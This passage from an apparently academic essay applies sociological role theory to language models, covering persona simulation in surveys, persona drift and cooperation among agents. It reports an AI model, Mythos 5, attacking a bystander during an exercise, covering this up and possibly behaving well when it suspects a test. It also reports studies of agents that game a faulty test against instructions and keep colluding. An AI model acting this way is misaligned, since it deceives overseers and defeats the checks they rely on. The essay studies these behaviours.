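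On this reading, AISI's direct questions elicited the role of a conscientious adviser, the exercise elicited the role of a determined attacker, and the behaviour in each case followed the norms of the role. Covering up when challenged is also part of the attacker's role. Behaving well when a test is suspected might be too, since models are trained on a great deal of text about AI systems that behave when watched. The gap between answers and conduct would then be a conflict between roles, like the one Dahrendorf's Dr Schmidt faced when a party meeting fell on his child's birthday, and explaining it would not require positing an id.

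The reply is convincing about the paperclips. It fits the replay less well, because a player who knows that the target is a bystander also knows that it is not part of the game. To explain why Mythos 5 went on anyway, the defender has to suppose that it was playing someone who would do so. Human text contains nearly every kind of person, so a defender can always find a character who fits. But the explanation is circular, because the defender chose the character to match the attack.

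The reply therefore cannot be refuted if its defenders claim only that some character in human text would have acted this way. It becomes testable if they predict which character a particular situation will call up before they see the result. Even a correct prediction would not make Mythos 5 an actor that follows its norms, because the model accepted a norm when questioned and broke it when working, whether or not it changed characters in between.

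### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time. The predictions below are inferences from each explanation, and its supporters might put them differently.

| Change | Training on task results | Learned script | Agency outside the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the same obstacle in dull office work, with no hackers or rebellious machines | Misconduct continues if it helps to finish the task | Misconduct becomes much rarer | Misconduct continues if it serves the hidden aim |
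| Add or remove stories of misbehaving AI in pretraining, with the same rewards afterwards | Little change | Misconduct rises or falls with the stories | Little change |
| Let the model finish the task without the misconduct | Misconduct stops | A malicious character carries on, and a keen player stops | Misconduct continues if it serves the hidden aim |
| Arrange a task that the model can finish only if the target is real | Bad arguments now favour "real" | Bad arguments still favour "simulated", as in a hacking exercise | No clear prediction |

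Some evidence bears on the first two explanations. The agent that deleted another team's file was doing a routine clean-up and had no obvious script of rebellion to follow, which favours the explanation based on task pressure. A defender of the role-player explanation could answer that careless employees are common in human text. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that supports the role-player explanation. In that study, extra descriptions of badly behaved AI during pretraining made the finished assistant behave worse, and extra descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Stories evidently affect behaviour, though rewards could affect it too.

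The last experiment would be the most informative, because it would also remove the weakness in AISI's evidence of bias. Researchers could give a model a target that really is simulated and a task that requires a real one, such as reporting a fault to a human programmer. If Mythos 5 then argued poorly that a simulated programmer was human, the push to finish the task would be a good explanation, and confusion or habits from hacking exercises would be bad ones.

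## Does the assigned role settle what a language model does?

A defender of the role-player account can always suppose that Mythos 5 had switched to another character when it attacked the programmer. That explanation is less plausible in experiments where researchers tell a model who it is and see whether it behaves accordingly. If a model were nothing but its roles, as Dahrendorf's test requires, its conduct would follow from the description, regardless of whose model played the part.

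Researchers usually give the model a short description of a person, such as "a 45-year-old white man who is a strong Republican." The model then answers a pollster's questions as that person. Because its answers vary by chance, researchers either ask the same question many times or record the probability the model assigns to each answer. They compare the results with the answers of real people who fit the description, or with the same model's answers when it plays someone else.

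Repeated sampling is easy to misread. If a language model answers a question a hundred times from the same description of a Republican, the answers might represent a hundred different Republicans or one Republican asked a hundred times. Real Republicans differ from one another, but each mostly gives the same answer when asked again.

### The same persona in five models

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) reports 214 simulations of a small social network. The researchers took the personas from Moltbook, a real social network whose members are AI agents. Each persona consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. Five open models from different companies played these personas, and the researchers rotated the assignments so that different models played the same persona.

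The simulations produced 145,090 posts and comments. The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier to identify the persona and the model behind each text from its words and letter sequences. It picked the right persona out of 43 in 32.6 per cent of cases, against 2.3 per cent by chance. It picked the right model out of five in 92 per cent of cases, and in 90 per cent when the personas were not in its training data.

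The roles clearly had an effect. Picking the right persona out of 43 is much harder than picking the right model out of five, so we can't conclude from the two figures that the model matters three times as much as the persona. But if the role settled everything, nobody could tell the models apart. GLM-4 often wrote that something "beautifully captures" or "resonates deeply", whatever its persona. OpenAI's gpt-oss repeatedly mentioned audit trails and Merkle roots, which are used to check whether data has been altered.

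These habits affected how other agents responded. The same persona received 8.9 comments per post when the model Magistral played it and 11.5 when gpt-oss did. In networks with two models, the choice of model explained 10.2 per cent of the variation in comments per post and the persona explained 8.6 per cent. With four models, the figures were 31.7 and 5.6 per cent. Once the researchers controlled for the style and length of the posts, neither the model nor the persona explained much more of the variation, so the other agents were apparently reacting to the writing.

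A defender could say that the remaining behaviour comes from a second role, the Assistant, showing through the first. This fits a phrase Magistral often uses, "ah user", which is an odd way to address another member of a social network. It fits the Merkle roots less well, because repeatedly mentioning them isn't expected of a helpful assistant.

Vocabulary is a fairly superficial trait, though. An actor may use the same accent for Hamlet and Falstaff without changing what either character does. The personas also had little detail, and the models were much smaller than the leading ones. The experiment shows that the role doesn't fully determine a model's behavior, but not that the rest comes from aims of the model's own. Roles don't fully determine people's behavior either, which is why a stranger could not tell from Schmidt's positions whether he taught well.

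### Simulated people who are too typical

When researchers compare simulated people with real ones, the assigned role seems to predict the simulated answers too well. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of people who had answered three American surveys. The simulated Democrats and Republicans were further apart than the real ones, and members of the same party were more alike. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among the real respondents.

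In the simulated public, opinions on unrelated matters, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as they should have been. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold a consistent set. Almost everyone in the simulated public held consistent opinions, as the politically engaged do. Of the three models, GPT-6.1-Sol, the only leading commercial one, produced the most extreme results. It was also the only one that answered all of a person's questions together, which may have made its answers more consistent.

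*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found similar exaggeration in four other models. Political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but in the most extreme case it explained about 67 per cent of the variation in a model's answers.

To see how these percentages are calculated, suppose that equal numbers of liberals and conservatives rate their confidence in banks from 1 to 10. The variation between the groups is the square of half the gap between their averages, and the variation within them is the square of the standard deviation within each group. The share that politics explains is the variation between the groups divided by the sum of the two.

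| | Liberal average | Conservative average | Spread within each group | Share explained by politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5% |
| Simulated people | 4.0 | 7.0 | 1.05 | 67% |

A model can therefore inflate the share by pushing the groups apart or by making their members more alike. Bang and colleagues found both.

Anyone who knows only a woman's politics should be very unsure what she thinks of banks, so a good simulation given only demographics would spread its answers to reflect that uncertainty. Chen and colleagues also compared the models with simple predictors built from real people's answers, using the same demographics. One was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people of a certain kind. On American attitudes, the models at best tied with the lookup table. On questions about values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage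 points less accurate than the simple predictor.

Models can exaggerate some differences between groups and miss others. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), researchers registered their predictions before real people answered. The simulated respondents ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but they agreed with one another more than people did. On a question about how long people kept their windows open, the model failed to predict that city residents kept theirs open longer. It also predicted a difference between Black and White respondents, but the real difference was much smaller and in the opposite direction.

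Bang and colleagues tried to make simulated respondents less uniform by making the model's answers more random or telling it to avoid stereotypes. The answers became more varied overall, but because respondents contradicted themselves rather than because they differed from one another. With one model, respondents' consistency from one asking to the next was only 33 to 59 per cent of real people's consistency over ten days.

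They had more success when they gave each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of values and lasting disagreements with their party. For example, a Democrat with little interest in politics might be noticeably more conservative than her party on taxes but not on abortion. When the researchers made all the methods equally consistent, their method came closest to the human pattern of correlations in all six comparisons. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) likewise reports more variety among agents built from a person's survey answers than among those built from demographics alone.

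These simulated people are more lifelike, but somebody had to write their individuality into the description. A real Democrat who disagrees with her party about taxes probably has her own reason, such as a struggling business, whereas the simulated one disagrees because of a random number. She is still *homo sociologicus*, because she only follows the expectations she was given, even though there are more of them.

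Models also seem to rely heavily on roles when they judge people. *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* (Tak, 2025) describes a University of Southern California study that used nearly 26,000 synthetic events. The study compared models' impressions with those predicted by Affect Control Theory, a sociological theory of how people evaluate an event based on who acted, what they did and whom they did it to. Most of the models, which included GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek, based their impressions mainly on who the actor was. In the extreme case, such a model would rate a teacher about the same whether he praised a pupil or hit one.

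The researchers compared the models with the theory's predictions, not with new ratings from people, so errors in the theory could explain some of the gap. But the theory rests on a good deal of evidence about people, and it would have to be badly wrong for the action to affect people's ratings as little as it affected the models'. Further training on human preferences did not reliably narrow the gap. It made some models more extreme and moved others further from the theory.

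### How training for one role affects the others

Training a model to be the Assistant may partly explain why its responses are so uniform. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) treats a pretrained model as a mixture of all the people who might be speaking. A description listing only a few traits fits an enormous number of people, and the pretrained model in effect picks one of them each time. Post-training then gives the model a single, predictable voice.

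Kang and colleagues compared seven models before and after post-training, using real conversations. The post-trained models gave high probabilities to their own replies and much lower ones to what people had written. The pretrained models gave nearly equal probabilities to both. Pretrained models have their own faults, such as replies that wander off the subject or lose track of what the person wanted. The best results came from having a pretrained model draft several replies and a post-trained one choose among them without changing the wording.

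Binz, Akata and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), using records of 208,021 people who took part in psychological experiments. In nearly every comparison, the pretrained version of a model predicted people's responses better than the post-trained one. The average differences were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, but they are growing. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The gap was among the widest in reasoning tasks, perhaps because people make characteristic mistakes that developers train models to avoid.

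Binz and colleagues also gave the models details about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions. Nationality may not matter much in deciding whether "bunkpunk" is a word, but age does make a difference in experiments on development, and the descriptions were no more useful there. A persona can therefore change what a model says without bringing it closer to what a particular person of that kind would do.

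The people that language models simulate may be uniform partly because post-training prepares the models so thoroughly for one role that they bring some of it to every other. Other training can undo some of this. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that training models directly on people's answers brought the length and variety of the models' answers closer to the human pattern, while instructing them to write like an ordinary person did less. Post-training may not fully explain stereotyping, though. Chen and colleagues tested only chat models, so they could not tell how much stereotyping was present before post-training.

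### Whether a persona's effect carries over

Dahrendorf thought roles exist independently of the people who fill them. A school's expectations of a teacher, for example, should not change because a new person takes the job or somebody rewords the contract. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* whether the effects of personas are similarly stable.

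They changed one attribute at a time and measured how far the model's answer moved. For a choice between A and B, the effect of an attribute is

log(P(A) / P(B)) with one value − log(P(A) / P(B)) with the other

Zhou and colleagues measured the effects of 57 attributes in small open models, using questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments. If a model chooses a risky investment 50 per cent of the time as a cautious person and 73 per cent of the time as a bold one, the effect of boldness is about 1 in log-odds.

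In OLMo-3, post-training on example answers strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the model's answers came to depend less on gender in all three kinds of task. The pattern of changes helped to predict that model's answers to new questions but was much less useful for other models. When the researchers applied one model's pattern to another and adjusted only its overall strength, it predicted answers less well in 40 of 42 cases than assuming that training had changed every attribute's effect in the same proportion.

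When the prompt was reworded, too, measuring the pattern again worked better than reusing the old one in all six pairs of models tested this way. The old pattern often worked better when only the examples in the prompt, or the country in which the person lived, changed. Many of these differences were modest, and larger models may be more consistent. But a researcher who has found how much religion affects one model's answers cannot assume that the result will hold for a new model or a new wording. To that extent, the "role" in these experiments is specific to a particular model and prompt, which is not how Dahrendorf understood roles.

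### Simulated subjects in social science

Granovetter criticized Michael Piore for describing workers whose class background alone determined how they made decisions. A simulated Republican who holds every opinion that Republicans are supposed to hold is much like those workers. None of these researchers appears to put it in Wrong's terms, but their results suggest that social scientists who use such subjects may unintentionally bring back the oversocialized actor. If a sociologist simulates a town to measure how strongly party loyalty governs people's opinions, the result will be too strong because the model already exaggerates the effect.

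Inaccurate simulations can also lead to bad practical decisions. Chen and colleagues examined what would happen if a team used simulated answers to decide which group of people to target. The simulated gaps between groups were two to four times too large, and the team would have targeted the wrong group in half of the American cases.

Defenders of simulated subjects mostly accept that the simulations are imperfect. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, call these subjects *homo silicus* and compare them with *homo economicus*, which is also unrealistic but useful to researchers. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4 whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They assigned it six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and tested four price rises, collecting 100 answers for each combination of outlook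 and price. GPT-4 rated the rises as less fair under the socialist outlook than under the libertarian one, and rated larger rises as less fair than smaller ones. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same.

Such uniformity would be absurd in a sample of 100 libertarians, but it is unremarkable if one libertarian is answering 100 times. Horton and colleagues instead get variety by mixing simple types. They told some agents to care only about their own payoff in a set of games about dividing money, others only about the total payoff, and others only about equality. The agents followed these instructions almost perfectly. The researchers then looked for the mixture that best matched real players, which for GPT-4o was 53 per cent selfish, 37 per cent concerned with the total and 10 per cent concerned with equality. In new games, such mixtures had about half the error of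 models with no persona.

The selfish agents are *homo economicus* played as a role, since they calculate only because somebody told them to.

Horton and colleagues attach conditions to their case. Researchers should check the agents against human data from a related setting, choose personas on the basis of a theory, and prefer subjects that people have written about a lot. Giving the agents hobbies or favourite television programmes did little to improve the predictions. The results are for developing ideas and planning experiments, and people still have to confirm them. (All three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the documentation for their simulation software, and Horton advises Anthropic.)

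Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Simulating Subjects*, are also hopeful but consider checks against human data essential. Their list of weaknesses includes uniformity and the lack of a body, which Wrong would have put near the top. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, adds that researchers should generate each simulated person separately, because a model's later answers can depend on the order of the earlier ones. Madden also recommends checking each social group, since a good overall average can hide a bad error about one of them. Madden cites agents built from long interviews, which predicted the interviewees' survey answers nearly as well as the interviewees' own earlier answers did.

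This defence is close to Dahrendorf's argument that a model of the human being needs only to predict well, though Horton and colleagues have some predictions to support it and Dahrendorf had none. Their conditions protect a researcher who wants to find out which questions are worth asking real people, but offer less protection to one who wants to know how strongly roles govern conduct, because the simulations are most distorted on that point.

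### Falling out of the role

A model may also stop following its assigned role as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, which found that models can depart noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of simulated conversation. One proposed explanation is that the opening instructions influence the model less as the conversation grows. Models often return to their default manner, and their tendency to agree with users may make disagreeable characters especially hard to maintain.

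The position of the instructions seems to matter as well as their content. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents whose persona is still visible in the conversation but is no longer in the privileged instructions at the top. Such agents can stop treating the persona as their role and revert to their default identity.

Models can also drift from their default Assistant role when coding, although Lu and colleagues saw little drift there over short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organizations in much longer coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some models began to drift almost at once, others began after dozens of steps, and one hardly drifted. Summarizing the earlier work did not reliably restore the Assistant role, but a short reminder largely did.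 The models were continuing other agents' recorded sessions, so they may behave differently in their own.

Parsons's actor would not need the reminder, because he keeps his norms even in a town where nobody knows him. But someone who has internalized a role can still depart from it. Bahrdt's lecturer changed his role by performing it. In *Too human to model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026) identify a conflict between keeping a simulated person consistent and letting the person's role develop. A simulated teacher must sometimes change to be realistic, but is useless to a researcher if the changes happen for no reason.

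The Assistant's drift looks more like a response to the user than like development. Lu and colleagues found that a user's latest message predicted fairly well how close the next reply would be to the Assistant, but not how far that reply would move from the previous one. Someone who thinks the role settles what the model does could say that the model takes on another role each time it drifts, but then the user assigns the roles, often without knowing it.

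## Do language models respond to particular others and shared history?

Granovetter's test is whether an actor treats an old partner and a stranger alike, as the oversocialized actor does. A chatbot that drifts out of its role is responding to what its user writes, but it would drift the same way with anyone who typed the same words.

A language model without memory passes this test automatically, because it starts every conversation with no record of earlier ones. *Love for Believable AI* (2026) observes that the ten-thousandth conversation with the same person matters no more than any other. All social influence on such a model is already in its weights, the numbers set by training, just as the oversocialized actor's upbringing is over before he meets anyone. Lee and colleagues note that commercial chatbots serve billions of users without forming lasting relationships.

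A model with no record of its past dealings passes this test automatically, so the result isn't very informative. A man with severe amnesia also greets old friends as strangers, which reflects his memory loss and doesn't show how he treats friends he remembers. The test becomes more informative when a model has a record of its past dealings.

### What a record of the past changes

Leibo and colleagues contrast strangers, who follow norms, with friends, who act on their shared history. This contrast also applies to how conduct changes. One person can quickly ruin a friendship but can't change a norm alone. Two people can also agree on something that differs from the wider norms. For example, a manager and an employee may both understand that the employee leaves early on Fridays to collect her child, although her contract doesn't mention it. As people get to know each other, their roles and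 social identities should have less effect on how they behave together.

In this theory, a relationship can affect people in two ways. They can recall their history with someone when they meet, or long experience can change their brain so that they respond differently to anything involving that person. A deployed language model can only recall the history, from whatever record its software has saved.

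Such a record can be simple. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), two linked agents each choose a convention, gaining 100 points if their choices match and losing 50 if they don't. The software adds both choices and the result to each agent's list, drops the oldest entry when the list is full, and puts the list into plain English before the next choice. The entries do not include the partner's name, so an agent can pick up a local custom but cannot learn which partners to trust.

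Relationships seem to need a longer record. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents negotiated over limited time, and they formed coalitions and returned favours only when their memory lasted through several rounds. The paper suggests that they did so when they expected a long-term benefit, as a calculating actor also would. Agents can also form habits that depend on the record but not on the partner. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that agents with a full history often kept colluding after the reward for it had ended, and that collusion could also outlast a change of partner.

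A lasting team can keep its memory outside the model. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026), six agents each held one passage of text, and only two of the passages helped to answer the questions. A separate algorithm recorded which colleagues had been useful to each agent. When the same agents returned for another 40 questions, this record changed whom they consulted, though the researchers detected no improvement in their answers. Because the agents' working relationships consisted of statistics in a file, anyone could copy the file to a different model, which would then have the old team's preferences without having worked with it.

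### Cheating teammates

Agents can also influence one another without a shared past. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the faulty test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the test.

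In Vaid's main experiments, which all used one OpenAI model, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

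Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest code of its six neighbours, without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

This is clearly social influence, and an actor who kept the same norms in every setting would not show it. But the neighbours in these networks are hardly neighbours in Granovetter's sense. Each was only a source of code to the others, and they had no history of helping each other or letting each other down.

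Vaid's other comparisons suggest that the example mattered much more than who had set it. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no author, the number cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Attributing the cheat to a teammate made no difference, nor did a chat message in which the cheater recommended it. One comparison points the other way, though even there it did not matter which teammate set the example. All 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt.

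Vaid offers two explanations, neither of which involves a relationship: an accepted cheat acts as permission, and it shows agents a method that works. The permission explanation has support, because 30 of 68 lone agents with no example to copy still cheated when the instructions merely stated that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted.

In one experiment, warnings from honest teammates cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84, so the agents did respond to what colleagues told them. But Vaid never varied the history between an agent and a particular colleague, so the experiments can't show whether an agent would more readily follow a colleague who had helped it than one who had misled it. Colleagues' influence also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

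### Choosing contacts and reading a community

In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) examined whether language models choose contacts as people do. They asked older models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to choose contacts using information about each candidate. The models tended to choose popular people, friends of friends, and people similar to the character they were playing. A shared favourite colour affected their choices about as much as a shared hobby. In a network based on a real company, though, the models tended to choose people unlike their characters, because those playing employees chose managers.

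The researchers measured these preferences with a statistical model of choice. In a test based on Facebook friendships at Caltech, Llama 3 chose from 15 possible contacts each time. Its coefficient for similarity was 2.43, so a contact one standard deviation more similar had about 11 times the odds of being chosen (exp(2.43) ≈ 11). The same increase in shared friends multiplied the odds by 2.3, and the same increase in popularity multiplied them by 1.3.

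*Human nature also manifests in AI*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes a survey in which people made the same choices as the models and ranked their reasons almost identically, but varied more from one person to another. The preference for friends of friends brings in the wider network that Granovetter thought other theories ignored. However, the models chose among people described by lists of features, none of whom had ever helped or cheated them. A model could make all these choices from general knowledge of how friendships form.

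Models also respond to information about what a community believes. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, had three open models advise a user on a single game with an anonymous partner. In one of the games, called Snowdrift, both players gain 3 dollars if at least one of them cooperates. Cooperating costs 1.50, which the players split if both do it. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, the user can expect

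1.5 + 0.75*p* from cooperating, and 3*p* from not cooperating

The two are equal when *p* is 2/3. Above that, a calculating player leaves the work to the partner.

Klingborg and colleagues told the models what share of the community thought it good to cooperate. When the prompt did not say why this should matter, the models tended to recommend cooperation less often as the share rose. They treated the community's belief as a sign that the partner would cooperate, and advised the user to take advantage. When the prompt added that the user also cared about conforming and about acting consistently with stated beliefs, the models generally recommended cooperation more often as the share rose.

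In the formula for the supplier and his bad goods, a few sentences in the prompt had changed the norm weight. The same model could behave like either the oversocialized or the undersocialized actor that Granovetter criticized. But both versions of the game leave out the ongoing relationships he thought were missing from those conceptions, because the user knows nothing about the partner and will never meet them again.

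*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) reports a similar response to an anonymous message board. In its simulation, 225 agents chose where to live, and a move that benefited one agent could leave the population as a whole worse off. Agents built on o1-mini and o3-mini gave up more of their own advantage when they could read and endorse one another's posts. The posts were unsigned, so the agents can't have been acting out of loyalty to anyone in particular.

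### When a partner's record varies

Game theorists distinguish two reasons for helping someone, as *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) explains. In *direct reciprocity*, the same two players meet repeatedly and each responds to how the other has treated them, so helping depends on their shared history. In *indirect reciprocity*, players help those who are known to have helped others, which requires only a reputation that anyone can look up.

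Most experiments that vary a partner's record deal with reputation. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) let a model send some of its 10 dollars to another player, who received triple that amount and could return as much of it as they liked. They showed the model how the other player had treated earlier participants. They also trained versions of the model on invented documents that described most users of AI assistants as either helpful or exploitative.

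A generous record raised the amount both versions sent. But the version that had read about exploitative users sent $7.30 to an ordinary person with ten generous exchanges on record, and only $3.70 to a user of AI assistants with the same record. When the record was exploitative, it sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a random device that had returned the same amounts. So the model's behavior depends on who the partner is, at least in the sense of what kind of partner it is. An oversocialized actor could also behave this way, since he judges people by category.

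Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, came closer to testing the effect of a shared past. They invented earlier quiz rounds in which the other contestants had agreed with the model in none, some or all of them, then had those contestants support or contradict its next answer. According to Lee and colleagues, this earlier rapport affected how easily a misleading consensus swayed the model. But the model may also treat past agreement as a sign that a contestant is reliable, so it could be weighing evidence rather than siding with an ally.

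Even when a language model plays the same partner repeatedly, the partner's behavior may not be the main influence on its choices. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that agents responded more strongly to their own previous move than to their partner's. Four models were more likely to cooperate after their partner had cooperated, but a Qwen model was less likely to.

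*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that models respond to particular others. It covers 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made separate decisions about the same kinds of partner, and could now keep points for itself.

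In the most informative version, Chen wrote the ten rounds in advance so that an agent's personal experience conflicted with its group's norm. Members of each group generally favoured their own, but one member of the agent's group had always given it at most 2 points, and one outsider had always given it at least 8. An agent that followed its group's norm would favour the stingy member. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents favoured the generous outsider instead, in the most extreme case by almost nine points out of ten. On the four smallest models, agents favoured the stingy member.

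The payoffs do not easily explain this, because each decision was separate and the outsider could not return the points. But an agent that had just played ten rounds might have expected another, so the economist's explanation, the hope of future business, is not entirely ruled out.

Chen also tested whether the agents recognized individuals. When group names were hidden, agents still favoured familiar members of their own group, but on 14 of the 15 models this favouritism almost disappeared when the same candidates appeared under new names. On 11 models, new names made no difference if the group names were visible. Since everyone had behaved as their group did, the agents apparently did not need to tell individuals apart.

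Claude Opus 5.5 hardly favoured its own group, even after watching everyone else do so, but it gave a generous outsider about four points more than a stingy member of its own group. Its conduct depended more on how a particular agent had treated it than on its group's norm.

In a further experiment, two named members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along. With most models, the agent then gave much less to uninvolved members of the group. Apologies and repayment restored some of its stated attachment to the group, but a public reprimand from the other members restored the most. With the stronger models, the agent still gave the two offenders almost nothing 15 rounds after the episode ended, whatever anyone had done to make amends.

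After an agent changed groups, some models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, continued to reward former colleagues who had been good to it, while treating unknown members of the old group as outsiders. The GPT-4 models and o4-mini stopped favoring former colleagues after the move. Leibo and colleagues' expectation that personal experience comes to outweigh social identity therefore holds for some models but not others.

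These results depend on wording. When Chen described the history in ordinary prose, its effect disappeared in some of the small and mid-sized models, and Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for the nine strongest models. It is hard to argue that those models, when they have a record of their past, treat everyone in the same position alike.

### The case for an interactionist approach

Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that researchers cannot predict what groups of models will do by testing the models one at a time. They draw on a long dispute in psychology over whether people's conduct depends more on their character or their situation. Interactionists hold that the two work together. A timid man may be bold among his brothers, and neither his timidity nor his brothers' presence alone would explain this.

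Language models suit this approach because they start with expectations about social life from their training. Older research on artificial agents mostly used reinforcement learning, in which agents began with no knowledge and learned everything from rewards and from one another. A language model also adapts to the text it receives from other agents. That text depends on how the others have adapted to earlier text, including the model's own, so small differences at the start can grow. Ferrarotti and colleagues want researchers to change one part of such a system at a time to identify causes, to measure how information spreads through it, and to develop a sociology of machines that doesn't assume theories about people will apply to them.

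The evidence for the general claim is good. Vaid's agents had the same weights whether they cheated 7 per cent of the time or 94 per cent. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can strengthen individual models' biases, create new ones or overturn their preferences, and that the outcome depends on group size, though not proportionally. Theories about people may not apply to models. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) noted in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* that people cooperate more when they keep the same neighbours, whereas the models of that time cooperated more when everybody mixed.

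Granovetter might still have found the proposal incomplete. A crowd can change how a person behaves even if he knows nobody in it. A theory that includes only the model's dispositions and current surroundings would explain this kind of influence, but it would predict the same response to an old partner and a stranger who sent the same message. To meet his objection, interactionists would have to count the history between two particular agents as a separate cause.

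### An experiment on partners and their past

One way to test this is to have a language model play the supplier who can ship bad goods. Its instructions are always the same and include the norm that suppliers ship good goods. Cheating always gains it 6 points, this is its last deal with the buyer, and nobody else will hear about it. The prompts differ only in who the buyer is and what the buyer did before. For example, the buyer may once have paid early, at some cost, to keep a supplier in business.

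The predictions below are inferences from each picture of the actor.

| Buyer in the last deal | Calculates gain | Follows general norms | Goes by reputation | Goes by relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with no record | Cheats | Honest | May cheat | May cheat |
| Stranger who rescued a different supplier | Cheats | Honest | Honest | May cheat |
| Partner who rescued this supplier | Cheats | Honest | Honest | Honest |

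The important comparison is between the two rescuers, whose deeds differ only in who benefited. Kumar and colleagues varied what partners had done to others, and Chen varied what partners had done to the agent itself, but neither compared the two. The other controls can follow *SODE* (2026), which keeps the payoffs of a one-off game fixed, varies a stranger's public record, and in one condition tells the agent that its choice is anonymous and will not affect any record.

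Nobody can apply a general norm of repaying favours without knowing what has passed between the two people involved. A defender of the oversocialized picture who uses that norm to explain why a supplier spares his rescuer would therefore concede most of Granovetter's point. Researchers could also test for an understanding between two parties that no general norm supplies. Suppose one buyer has come to accept late deliveries, and in return the supplier fills that buyer's rush orders at no extra charge. If the supplier then delivers late to that buyer but on time to a new one with the same contract, the difference comes from the supplier's history with the first buyer.

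The researchers should run every condition in several wordings, since Chen's results changed with the wording. They should also give strangers an equally long but uneventful history, and swap the names in the record, as *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* did with its saved statistics, so that the rescuer is a buyer who is not part of the last deal. If the supplier is just as honest after the swap, it was responding to a story about kindness in the prompt rather than to the buyer who had been kind.
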